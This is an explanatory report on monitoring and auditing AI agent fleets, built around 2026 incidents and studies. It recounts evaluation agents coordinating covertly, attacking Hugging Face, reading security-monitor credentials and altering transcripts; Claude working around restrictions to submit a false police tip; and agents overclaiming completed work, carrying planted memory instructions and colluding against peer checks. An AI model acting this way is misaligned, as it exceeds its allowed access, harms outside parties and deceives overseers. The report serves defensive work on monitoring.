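The alert on July 19 came from agents breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, separately from the attack on Hugging Face. Their unusual requests triggered it at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring, so an operator should keep them out of reach of any system its agents can enter.

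Shutting down all the models took even longer. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had stopped all work involving the internal research models behind most of the attack, but on July 29 it found and shut down one more version that was still in light use. An operator can't stop a whole cohort quickly without a complete list of where each model is running.

### Who noticed first

The companies' accounts differ partly because they describe different discoveries. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that a system using AI models to sort through security records flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals. The company did not yet know which model was behind the attack.

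Hugging Face gave a less favorable account in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a detailed timeline it published later, on July 27. According to the summary in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several layers of security had produced signals during the attack, but the company had not connected them or raised their severity as it should have. Both accounts can be true if the company connected the signals late. The agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on July 13, after Hugging Face's security team had cut their access. That was about two and a half days after they first obtained data from the company's servers, and most of that time fell on a weekend.

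OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement, on July 21, that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The sentence follows a description of the attack on Hugging Face, so a reader could conclude that OpenAI itself had detected that attack. But according to the August report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, after Hugging Face's disclosure, as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI detected the activity in its own systems on July 19 and saw no connection to Hugging Face at that time.

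The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and had also come across the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI learned of its role from this exchange. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws the same conclusion from a talk that OpenAI gave in August, but dates OpenAI's first contact to July 16, a day earlier than the technical report does.

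OpenAI's staff were the first to see agents exchanging messages, about seven weeks before Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its servers. Hugging Face was the first to detect that intrusion, about six days before OpenAI's alert. It could see what the intruder did but not who was running it. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know that the agents had attacked anyone.

OpenAI's August technical report says that with hindsight some of the early warnings "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post of the same day says they should have. The blog post's stronger wording fits the record better, because staff had seen the message board in May and again in June.

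### Messages on a public wiki

Agents also left messages for one another on a public German wiki from May to July 2026. Wikis usually keep a dated history of every edit, which lets outsiders examine such exchanges afterwards. Researchers have since studied the data from this wiki statistically.

While the messages were appearing, a wiki's administrators could have seen the edits but might not have known that AI agents were making them or who ran the agents. The operator's network records could show that its instances were visiting the site. But a single agent editing a wiki page may be doing its job, and the edit becomes suspicious only if other instances read it and reply.

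OpenAI reviewed its own training runs and found that unauthorized communication often began when one agent left a note in an outside system, usually as a memory aid for itself. Other agents found the note, inferred that they were not alone and began using the system to cooperate. If the exchange on the wiki started the same way, its first message would have looked harmless.

Counting messages would also have been misleading in OpenAI's case. During one training run that contributed to the internal research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. To detect that rise, a monitor would have had to judge what the messages contained.

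### Unintended actions on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal work. Some of these websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

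In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders through a Philadelphia police website in July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The table gives the dates for the wiki and the police tip.

| Date | Signal | Who could see it | What followed |
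|---|---|---|---|
| May to July | Agents' messages on a public wiki | Anyone who visited the pages, and the agents' operator through network records | Agents continued to use the wiki into July |
| July | False tip on the police website | The police, and Anthropic through its records of the run | The tip ended up marked as spam |
| About two months later | The same tip, in a review of past activity | Anthropic | Anthropic reported it |
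| October 9 | Anthropic's public report | Everyone | Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations |

Hugging Face noticed the harm to its servers and investigated. But someone who receives a tip that looks like spam has little reason to find out who sent it. An operator therefore can't count on complaints from outsiders to reveal an agent's smaller mistakes, and has to look for them in its own records.

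### Which signals could have come sooner

The table below compares four kinds of signal. The comparison is a judgment made in hindsight, assuming that the operator kept the necessary records and that someone acted on them.

| Signal | Hugging Face breach | Wiki messages | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | No | No | No |
| Individual traces | Yes, from the first notes in May | Yes, if they include the text of edits | Yes, on the day of the tip |
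| Use of a shared service | Yes, possibly from April 20 | Only if the agents reached the wiki through a common gateway | No |
| Many instances turning to the same new destination | Yes, at least a day before the breach | Yes, after several instances had visited | No, because one instance can send a tip |

The agents in all three incidents were running and responding, so heartbeats would have marked them as healthy. Progress counters would have kept rising while the agents wrote messages or searched for credentials.

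Heartbeats would have recorded an odd event early on July 12, when many ExploitGym runs stopped at the same moment, although they belonged to two batches with different start times. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. These runs included all the main attack coordinators they had identified, and the agents' activity against Hugging Face then fell considerably. An operator who saw the mass disconnection would have had good reason to ask what the instances had been doing, but the breach was already a day old.

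A program that the agents placed on Hugging Face's servers also produced a regular signal. It requested new commands every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day on each server where it ran continuously. Security tools can search network records for requests at such regular intervals. The program's requests went to a public dataset on Hugging Face, so a tool that looked only for contact with suspicious outside addresses would have missed them.

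The reasoning in individual agents' traces was often explicit. One agent wrote that its task was originally an exploit challenge but that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Others noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized, and a few refused to take part for that reason. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but had not applied them to these evaluations.

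Even a random sample of transcripts might have revealed the message board once it had grown. If the evaluations involved 30,000 agents, the 1,200 that used the board would be 4% of them, and a sample of 74 complete transcripts would have a 95% chance of including at least one of theirs. In the first few hours, when only about 50 agents had found the board, the same chance would have required about 1,800 transcripts. Because each transcript was long, an AI model would have had to do most of the reading.

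OpenAI could also have used earlier results to choose which runs to read first. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also used the board more. Long runs on unsolved tasks would therefore have been a good group to check.

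Traces are less useful if agents can change them. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, while OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see.

A trace was the best source for the police tip, because the incident was a single action by one agent. Anthropic could have found the tip the same day with a list of every form that agents submitted to outside websites. If evaluation agents submit only a few dozen forms a day, a person can read them all. For a customer-service fleet that submits thousands, software would have to pick out those sent to unfamiliar websites.

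**Use of a shared service.** Agents needed Artifactory to fetch software, so it was unusual for an agent to write a file there. An alert for every such file could have fired on April 20, almost twelve weeks before the breach. The alert would have been practical only if agents had no ordinary reason to write files there, and one unexplained file would not have revealed a plan to attack another company. The notes that followed in May would have been much stronger evidence.

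Because many agents shared one credential, Artifactory's log might not have shown which instance wrote a file. A rule based on files might also have missed the second message board, because agents left those messages in a different part of Artifactory. The number of entries would still have stood out, because agents wrote more than 70,000 messages and files in a little over five days, or more than 500 an hour, to a service meant for installing software.

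One signal was that agents began contacting the same new destination. The ExploitGym agents were not supposed to reach the internet, so a single connection to an outside website would have been enough for an alert. Their requests passed through Artifactory, which was allowed to contact the sites that distribute software packages, so a monitor would have had to check where Artifactory was connecting. On July 8, three days before the breach, it would have detected a visit to a public bug-tracking page. During July 10, it could have detected a growing number of agents turning to Hugging Face.

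The airline's instances might use the web every day, so it would need a threshold for how many instances must visit the same site to trigger an alert. Suppose each of its 1,000 instances visits one website a day, chosen at random from 10,000 rarely used ones. On an average day, about 47 of these sites would get visits from two or more instances, too many for staff to investigate. Five or more instances would visit the same site on the same day only about once every three and a half years. An alert at five would cause almost no false alarms, but it would miss a message board that only three or four instances used.

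Real visits are less random. If a rival airline goes bankrupt, hundreds of instances may open the bankruptcy notice on the same morning. The airline could reduce these false alarms by counting only sites its instances send text to, such as a wiki they edit.

### What the companies changed

Hugging Face fixed the flaws that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This change addresses the weakness described in its July 27 account only if the system rates the right signals as severe.

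Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The company advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations, which prevents a repeat of the police tip there. The suspension doesn't cover the company's internal use of Claude, where Claude also took unintended actions and where agents may need the web for their work.

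OpenAI made the most extensive changes. It blocked ExploitGym from running, removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and restricted outside connections. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior, on its latest models intended for release. On August 26, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Its changes to monitoring and response include the following:

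- AI monitors must read the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For models of the later Astra class, the rule covers all work with tools.
- OpenAI is adding sensors on host machines, tripwires that should attract only intruders, and automatic tests of whether its controls work.
- It is building tools that can stop all runs of a given evaluation, agent or type of work at once.
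- New rules will state which signals staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents, and who can stop or restart a run.

OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors' detection of the same kinds of behavior, so detecting this incident would be weak evidence that they would catch a different kind.

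The claim also leaves out the time spent on false alarms. If 30,000 runs each had a 0.1% chance of causing a false severe alert, responders would receive about 30. At half an hour each, these would take 15 hours, which a large company can manage. At 2%, 600 alerts would take 300 hours, and responders might start to dismiss them quickly.

Under a new rule, responders must pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, responders had confirmed that the port sweep was real and came from the agents. If the rule had been in force and the alert had counted as severe enough, they would have had to pause the run two weeks before the breach. OpenAI is also working on a system that would stop an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

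## False health reports and how to check them

In the incidents of 2026, heartbeats would have correctly shown that the agents were running. But health reports can also be false, and different kinds of false report need different defenses. An outsider may forge a heartbeat in an instance's name or resend an old one. An intruder who has taken over an instance can make it send false reports through its normal channel. An agent that nobody has tampered with may also describe its own work wrongly.

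| False report | Main defense | Why it works |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider forges a heartbeat | Signatures | The outsider doesn't have the instance's key |
| An outsider replays an old heartbeat | Sequence numbers and freshness checks | The server can tell that the message is old |
| A compromised instance sends valid but false reports | Records from other systems | The intruder controls the instance but not those systems |
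| An honest agent misreports its work | Comparing the report with the trace and the results | The record of the work contradicts the report |

### Signatures and sequence numbers

An instance signs a heartbeat with a private key, and the server checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed this exact message, but not when they signed it or that the message is true.

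Metere tested this defense in Enclawed, the lease system for agents on supercomputers. In one test, an outsider posed as one of the coordinators that grant leases and sent made-up evidence of misconduct by another coordinator. The evidence had no effect because the system checks every signature against its list of members and ignores who senders claim to be. Enclawed also signs each message's type along with its contents, so nobody can pass off a signed heartbeat as another kind of message.

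The Agent Status Protocol (ASP), the draft heartbeat standard, recommends a simpler method. Each agent has its own token, a secret that it sends with every message over an encrypted connection, and the server rejects any message whose token doesn't belong to the agent named in the message. Each agent needs its own token or key because if the airline's 1,000 instances shared one, a valid heartbeat would show only that it came from somewhere in the fleet, or from someone who had copied the secret.

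A copy of a signed heartbeat still has a valid signature, so stopping replays requires sequence numbers. In ASP, every message has a unique identifier and a sequence number that rises with each message from the same sender. The server ignores any message it has already processed. If a new message has a lower number than the last one, the server keeps it in the history but doesn't change the agent's current state. For example, if an instance reports in message 500 that it is healthy and in message 501 that its credentials have expired, a copy of message 500 can't make it look healthy again.

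Heartbeat sequence numbers have to keep rising after a restart. An instance that sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds sends 8,640 a day. If it crashed after a day and began again at 1, the server would treat its reports as out of date for the whole next day. The instance can avoid this by saving its last number to disk.

A sequence number proves that a message is newer than the last one the server accepted, but not how old it is. A heartbeat that spent an hour in a queue may still have the next number. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, lists three ways to check a message's age:

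- Timestamps, which require the two clocks to agree.
- Nonces, which are random numbers that the server sends and the instance includes in its signed reply. The reply can't be older than the question.
- Epoch identifiers, which are values that the server sends to everyone at intervals and that instances include in their messages.

If 1,000 instances each send a heartbeat every 10 seconds, giving every heartbeat its own nonce would mean sending out 100 nonces a second. A single epoch identifier every 10 seconds could serve the whole fleet, but the server couldn't tell a new message from one several seconds old.

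### Keys held in hardware

An intruder who gets into a host may copy a key from its disk and keep using it elsewhere after the airline has secured the host. A security chip prevents this by keeping the key inside and signing messages on request, so a signature proves that the sender had access to that chip. But an intruder who controls the host may also be able to request signatures, so a signed heartbeat can still be false.

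Enclawed keeps a log of every request to its security device, and the device signs the latest state of the log once a second. Anyone who rewrote the log before the last signature would need a new signature, which only the device can make. After twelve test scenarios, the log had recorded 6,451 signatures and passed verification. Such a log doesn't prevent misuse of the key, but it helps investigators work out afterward what the device signed.

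Even a system with hardware keys needs timeouts, because a device also can't report its own removal. Metere detached the device that 16 simulation processes shared. Their supervisors killed all 16, the first within 0.3 seconds, but the supervisors couldn't sign a report of tampering because the key had gone with the device. About 13 seconds later, the coordinators expelled the processes for not renewing their leases.

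### What attestation proves

A signature identifies a key, but the program using that key may not be the one the operator installed. Attestation can reveal the difference. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, calls its model of attestation RATS, for Remote Attestation Procedures. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, define three main roles:

- The attester produces evidence about its own state. In the airline's fleet, this would be a host machine.
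- The verifier checks the evidence against reference values, which describe the approved state.
- The relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. The airline's payment system could refuse refund requests from a host that fails the check.

The evidence consists of measurements, usually hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the software changes. Each layer of software normally measures the next before starting it. Firmware in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. The bootloader measures the kernel, the operating system's core, and the kernel can measure an application such as the agent's harness. The security chip then signs the measurements, along with the verifier's nonce if there is one.

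Birkholz and colleagues describe a use of attestation that works like a heartbeat. A timer in protected hardware restarts the machine unless the timer regularly receives fresh attestation results. This defends against malware that blocks restarts to hold a fleet of devices for ransom.

Sokolov tested attestation using a record of an agent's action and a fingerprint representing its model. The verifier accepted evidence with the expected fingerprint and a fresh nonce. When the fingerprint changed, as it would if someone swapped the model, the verifier reported a mismatch. It marked replayed evidence as expired. It also rejected a forged record attached to valid evidence, because the signed evidence contained a hash of the original record. Sokolov used an emulated security chip, so the test shows that the procedure works but not that real hardware would resist an attacker.

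The airline could attest the harness, prompt and tools on its own 50 machines. It couldn't attest the model, which runs on the provider's machines, unless the provider supplied evidence about those machines.

A simpler check compares an agent's parts with approved versions just before the agent runs. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated system that checks the model, the tools and a hash of the prompt, and refuses to run the agent if any of them differs. The checks run in the same process as the rest of the simulation and produce no signed evidence, so an outsider would have to trust that process. The system also doesn't recheck other agents that a request reaches later.

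Successful attestation proves that a machine had loaded software with the expected fingerprints, provided the chip and the reference values are sound. It can't prove that the model's actions are right. If an instance follows a hidden instruction in a customer's message and refunds the wrong person, attestation still succeeds because the harness, prompt and tools are the approved versions. Attestation also can't detect a poisoned memory, because an agent's memory changes in ordinary use and has no approved version to compare it with.

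*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that operators need attestation of an agent's capabilities as well as verification of the hardware it runs on. Other researchers have tried to extend attestation to behavior. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) presents a method for proving that an agent's response came from a run with a known guardrail, a program that screens an agent's inputs and outputs. The agent can stay private, but the guardrail may run correctly and still misjudge a harmful response.

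*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system for agents on supercomputers. It attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorized job and looks for patterns across agents in the same cluster. The airline might set a limit that refunds go only to the card that paid for the ticket. That would stop the refund to the wrong person, but not a refund of the wrong amount to the right card.

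### Whose report prevails

A compromised instance can send well-formed heartbeats and false reports indefinitely. For this reason, Gosmar and colleagues write in the ASP draft that no liveness mechanism alone can reveal one. They therefore let other programs report on an agent, using credentials that authorize them to do so, and set rules for when the reports conflict:

- **Whether the agent is running.** The server can mark an agent as unreachable, and a supervisor that runs the agent's process can mark it as crashed. Either mark overrides the agent's own report until the agent sends a new message.
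- **Whether the agent is healthy.** Other agents' reports of timeouts appear beside the agent's own report but don't replace it.
- **Whether the agent is under restriction.** A guardrail or an operator can mark an agent as quarantined, for example, and the agent can't clear the mark. An operator can clear a guardrail's mark, but a guardrail can't clear an operator's.

Suppose a guardrail flags one of the airline's instances as possibly following a hidden instruction and quarantines it. The instance then reports that it is healthy and under no restriction. The server keeps the quarantine, and the monitoring page shows it next to the instance's report. The server also records which credential was used to send each report, so investigators can see who sent it.

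The weaker rule for health makes sense because a timeout may be the caller's fault. If one agent's complaint could change another's status, a faulty or compromised agent could make healthy ones look broken. The draft leaves open whether several matching complaints should be enough to change an agent's status. That would depend on the complaining agents not being compromised together.

An operator who suspects an intruder should use a quarantine mark, because the agent's next message clears a "crashed" mark. The operator can also revoke the credential the agent uses for reporting. The server then rejects the agent's messages, and the agent soon appears as unreachable. Revoking that credential doesn't stop the agent from acting, so the airline would also have to revoke the agent's access to refunds, bookings and email.

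### Checking a report against other records

Suppose the airline compares one hour of reports from four instances with its other records. A normal instance handles six ten-minute conversations an hour and uses about 20,000 tokens in each, or about 120,000 an hour. Each of the four sends valid heartbeats and reports that it is healthy and has closed six cases.

| Instance | Tokens billed | Network connections | Cases closed in the airline's systems |
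|---|---|---|---|
| A | 118,000 | Usual services | 6 |
| B | 0 | Status server only | 0 |
| C | 310,000 | Usual services and an unfamiliar address | 6 |
| D | 121,000 | Usual services | 4 |

A's report fits the records. B never called the model, so it can't have done the work it reported. Its reporting code may have a bug, or another program may be sending the reports. C did its normal work but used about 190,000 extra tokens and contacted an unfamiliar address. An unusually long conversation could explain the tokens but probably not the address, so the airline should pause C and read its trace.

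D's report is probably an honest mistake. In Advani's simulated airline conversations, about one in ten ended with a false report of success. At that rate, the probability of two or more false reports in six conversations is

1 − 0.9⁶ − 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 11%.

More than 100 of the fleet's 1,000 instances would look like D every hour. The airline should correct the two cases, but it has little reason to suspect an intruder.

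This comparison requires separate credentials for each instance and records that the agents can't edit, since investigators found alterations in some of the OpenAI agents' transcripts from July 2026. Even then, it would miss an intruder who used C to issue just one wrongful refund an hour, because C's totals would look normal. To catch that, the airline would have to check each refund against the customer's booking.

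### Honest agents that misreport their work

In one of Metere's experiments, 16 agents each had to simulate a fluid at a different temperature and report its pressure. The prompt described the settings in prose, and twelve agents left out the option that applied them. Their simulations ran at the default temperature and for 4,000 steps instead of 10,000. According to Metere, these agents then labeled the results with their assigned temperatures. But Metere's table for this run shows that only eight agents reported any result, so probably fewer than twelve results were mislabeled.

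No agent both used its assigned temperature and reported the correct pressure. Enclawed still worked as intended, because it doesn't check settings or results. The wrong reports had the expected format, and Metere found the errors only by recomputing each pressure from the simulation's log.

A later prompt gave the exact command with short file paths, and 15 of the 16 agents then used the right temperature, but other errors remained. One agent reported a sum instead of an average, so it gave the pressure as 2,606 when the value in the log was 1.395. The agents used Gemma 4, a small model, so these error rates may not apply to larger ones. Metere advises organizations to set the inputs themselves, recompute results from the program's output and independently verify every number that informs a decision. The airline could follow this advice by having its payment system calculate each refund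 from the fare and the refund rules.

Larger models also misreport their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* describes a test in which twelve models had to review every file in a collection and report what they had covered. The collection was small enough for every model to read in full, and nothing in the instructions encouraged dishonesty. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as reading a file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. This share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

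Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. A program used the tool calls to determine which files each agent had read, so an AI judge only had to decide whether the agent's report matched that record. An operator could run the same check whenever a task has a list of items to cover.

Misreporting is also common in real work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from conversations between developers and coding agents and found a false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In one example, a user's database was missing tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist, but the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The user discovered this when the same errors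 came back.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector based on GPT-6 Astra. It splits a report into claims and checks each against the record of the work, guided by a list of common errors. It scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms for both honest and misleading reports. GPT-6 Astra scored about 80% when they only asked it to find unfaithful claims.

Advani's AI judges did much worse at spotting false reports of success. Checking each claim separately may explain part of the difference, but the studies also used different models and tasks. A macro-F1 score doesn't give the false-alarm rate, so an operator would have to measure that rate on its own reports.

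False reports do more damage when software acts on them. Many agent frameworks rely partly on the model's own signals to decide whether a task is finished. Wang and colleagues studied progress reports in a telecom simulation where one task required an internet speed of at least 200 megabits per second. The model reported the task done at 27.5, and the software stopped. The airline can avoid this by closing a refund case only when the payment system shows the refund.

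### Scheduled wake-ups that the model answers itself

Some agent software uses the word "heartbeat" for a scheduled wake-up, so that a personal assistant can act while its user is away, for example to file a weekly report. Nanobot, an open-source agent program, wakes the model every 30 minutes by default and tells it to read a file of scheduled tasks and carry them out, or to reply with a fixed phrase if nothing needs attention.

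The model writes this "all is well" reply itself, so the reply is evidence that the model was reachable and could answer, but not that nothing needed attention. A missing reply doesn't necessarily mean a crash, because Nanobot doesn't call the model if the file contains no tasks. An operator who wants to detect crashes needs ordinary heartbeats as well.

Scheduled wake-ups can also keep an attack going after the attacker has left. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang et al., October 2026) reports tests of personal-assistant agents built on five models. Once an agent had stored a planted instruction in its memory or task file, the instruction kept taking effect over five later rounds without measurable decline. For instructions stored in memory, the researchers repeated the same related request in each round, so these instructions would probably take effect less often in everyday use.

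The researchers also tested defenses that reach the model as text, such as a warning in its prompt. These mostly affected whether an agent stored the instruction, and usually made little difference after that. In one test, the researchers told agents that they could inspect their stored files and remove suspicious entries, but none did.

Signatures and attestation wouldn't reveal such an agent, because it uses its own key and runs the approved software. Xu and colleagues suggest controls outside the model, such as holding changes to stored files for review and limiting which outside addresses an agent can contact.

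An operator can also compare each "all is well" reply with the trace of the same wake-up. The trace should show the agent reading its task file and doing little else. If the airline's 1,000 instances woke every 30 minutes, there would be 48,000 wake-ups a day. A simple program could flag any wake-up in which an instance sent an email or issued a refund and then replied that nothing needed attention.

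## Detecting collusion between agents

The airline can expose an instance's false report by comparing it with what other agents and systems recorded. This works much less well if the other agents help hide the truth. Collusion is cooperation between agents toward a goal their operator did not intend, as when the agents OpenAI was evaluating planned an attack together through a package store. Monitors meant to catch coordination between agents have already missed some of it.

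### Why colluding agents defeat peer checks

Suppose three instances vote on every refund above $500, and each wrongly approves 10% of unjustified claims. If their mistakes are independent, a majority approves only 2.8% of these claims. If they always make the same mistakes, it approves 10%. If two of them agree in advance to approve certain claims, the majority approves all of them.

Copies of one model weaken a vote even if they do not collude. By the variance factor used earlier for correlated failures, ten copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8 independent votes. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the total cannot exceed 2 at that correlation.

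This figure can understate the damage colluders do. Two reviewers could vote normally on 9,990 refunds and coordinate on ten, and their measured correlation would barely change. The 3*f* + 1 rule for lease coordinators is also vulnerable. It assumes at most *f* faulty members, but one hidden instruction could affect every copy of a model.

Using different models makes shared mistakes somewhat rarer. At the correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured, ten models from different families would count as 3.0 independent votes, and ten from the same family would count as 2.4. But models from different companies can read each other's messages and agree on a plan.

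A separate monitor takes no part in the agents' conversation, so they can't negotiate with it. But it still reads text they wrote, which may contain instructions aimed at it, and if it runs on the same model as the agents, it may misjudge the same cases. Agents can't persuade ordinary software, so if the payment system calculates refunds itself, colluding agents can't raise the amount. However, such a check covers only what someone can write as a rule, so it can't determine whether a customer's medical emergency is genuine.

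*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how false claims spread among agents scheduling meetings. Several agents repeated the same lie, that a colleague was away all week. In most network layouts, the other agents' belief in it rose roughly in line with the number of liars. When each liar instead spread a different claim, agents with short paths to one another often checked with their neighbors and rejected the claims. These checks helped much less against the repeated lie.

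Nakamura and colleagues recommend checking agents' claims against shared records, such as the colleague's calendar, which would have exposed the lie no matter how many agents repeated it. In their tests, both checking claims and auditing private channels significantly reduced collusion.

### How a permutation test works

Timing and contact records can show which agents may be working together, even if the operator doesn't store their messages. But agents often act at the same time or contact each other by chance. A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a pattern like the one observed.

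Suppose two of the airline's instances, X and Y, leave eight notes in one booking record, in the order X, Y, X, Y, X, Y, X, Y. They might be holding a conversation. To test this, the airline can take these steps:

1. Count the neighboring notes that have different authors. Here all seven neighboring pairs do.
2. Leave the notes where they are and shuffle the names. Four Xs and four Ys have 70 possible orders.
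3. Count the changes of author in each order.
4. Calculate the share of orders that are at least as extreme as the real one. This share is the p-value.

| Changes of author | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of orders | 2 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 6 | 2 |

Only 2 of the 70 orders have seven changes, so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%. This one-sided test detects only unusually frequent changes. Orders with one change, such as X, X, X, X, Y, Y, Y, Y, are equally rare, but they suggest that each instance worked alone. A two-sided test counts both extremes and gives 4/70, or 5.7%. The airline therefore has to report the direction of an unusual result as well as its p-value.

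Thousands of notes have too many possible orders to list, so a computer samples perhaps 2,000 random shuffles. If none of them gives a result as strong as the real data does, the one-sided p-value is 1/2,001, since the calculation also counts the real order. That is about 0.0005, the lowest p-value possible with 2,000 shuffles.

Even a very low p-value doesn't show why the instances took turns. For example, a customer who kept calling back might have reached X and Y alternately.

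### Murtuza's study of the wiki messages

*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, October 2026) applied this kind of test to the public records of the German wiki that agents had used as a message board. The records contain 14,591 revisions of 4,579 pages, with labels for 3,103 agents. The investigators who released the records had already shown from the agents' posts that the agents were passing answers to one another. Murtuza wanted to measure how much the agents coordinated.

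The first test seemed to find an overwhelming amount of collusion. In all 2,286,667 pairs of edits made to the same page at about the same time, the two edits came from different agents (p = 0.0005). Murtuza became suspicious because this was true without exception.

The program had dropped every pair by a single agent before the test began, so 100% of the pairs left in the real data had different authors. In the small example, X, X, Y, Y, X, Y, Y, X, the author changes four times, which is the average for a random shuffle. A correct test gives a p-value of 63% for four or more changes. If the analyst keeps only the four pairs with different authors and then shuffles the names, 8 of the 70 possible orders have different authors in all four pairs, so the p-value falls to 11%. With two million pairs, practically no shuffle can match the real data, whatever the agents did.

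Murtuza's corrected test collected all pairs of edits to the same page within 24 hours before looking at who made them. It covered 606 agents with at least five edits each and left out eight busy general pages. Of the 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.55%) came from two different agents. If 606 equally active agents edited at random, about 99.8% of pairs would. The agents in the test therefore followed their own edits more often than chance would predict (two-sided p = 0.001). The direction of the effect was the same whether the test included every agent or only those with at least three, five or ten edits.

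Murtuza attributes the result to agents often making several edits in a row while building long pages of links. The result doesn't rule out collusion, because chance alone would put the cross-agent share near 99.8%, and coordination could raise it almost no further. Murtuza also notes that a more elaborate test could better account for how edits depend on one another. The airline could improve its test by shuffling names only among instances that did the same job in the same hour, so that ordinary work sessions also appear in the shuffled data.

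A few busy pages can easily dominate such a test. Including the eight general pages would have raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513. One of them was probably the wiki's front page, which 342 agents had edited 2,327 times. A page that nearly every visitor edits creates many cross-agent pairs even if no agents are coordinating.

The text of the edits gave much clearer evidence. Murtuza first searched for general words such as "message", "send" and "reply", and found only 33 revisions. A sample of the posts showed that the agents used other terms, including "relay", "cohort", "confirmed" and the numbers of question rounds. A search based on these terms marked 4,320 of 13,692 revisions (31.6%) as relay messages. Murtuza checked 132 of the marked revisions, and each contained at least one of the more reliable terms. This check doesn't show how many relay messages the search missed,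 or whether every marked revision passed on useful information.

Several other errors had hidden real behavior. The program gave each revision only one label, so broad categories absorbed rarer ones and four kinds of behavior had a count of zero. Page names were written differently in two files, so none of 5,217 deletions matched a page until Murtuza fixed the names, after which 3,969 did. Direct links in the records also showed that 53 agents had made 62 revisions recreating pages that a human moderator had deleted. Those agents may have acted together, but agents with the same task could also have done this independently.

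Pages averaged 0.6 fewer revisions in the week after a deletion than in the week before. Murtuza reads this as a sign that deletion usually discouraged further activity. However, a moderator can delete a page only after someone has edited it, so some decline is likely even if deletion discourages nobody.

An operator should check that a test for coordination can come out negative. The airline could run its whole analysis on records with randomly reassigned names, where it should find nothing unusual. It could also plant a few known exchanges to confirm that the test finds them. A result of exactly 0% or 100% is a reason to check the program before accusing any agents.

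### Comparing what agents write with what they do

An agent may discuss a plan without carrying it out, or gain from one it never mentions. Colosseum, a framework by Nakamura and colleagues, measures messages and actions separately. Its agents assign software tasks, schedule meetings, or move patients and supplies between hospitals. Each problem has a formula for the team's total reward, so the researchers can calculate what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently.

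An agent's regret is the best reward it could have had, given the others' choices, minus the reward it got. The coalition advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the suspected group's average regret. If two suspects have regrets of 1 and 3 while the others average 5, the advantage is 5 − 2 = 3. GPT-5.4 rates the evidence of collusion in the messages from 0 to 5.

The main experiment gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, with no suggestion that they should misuse it, and tested 19 models on the same problems with and without the channel. The coalition advantage rose with the channel in 11 models, but about half would rise by chance if the channel had no effect. The average increase was 0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so there was no reliable sign that the channel changed the agents' behavior.

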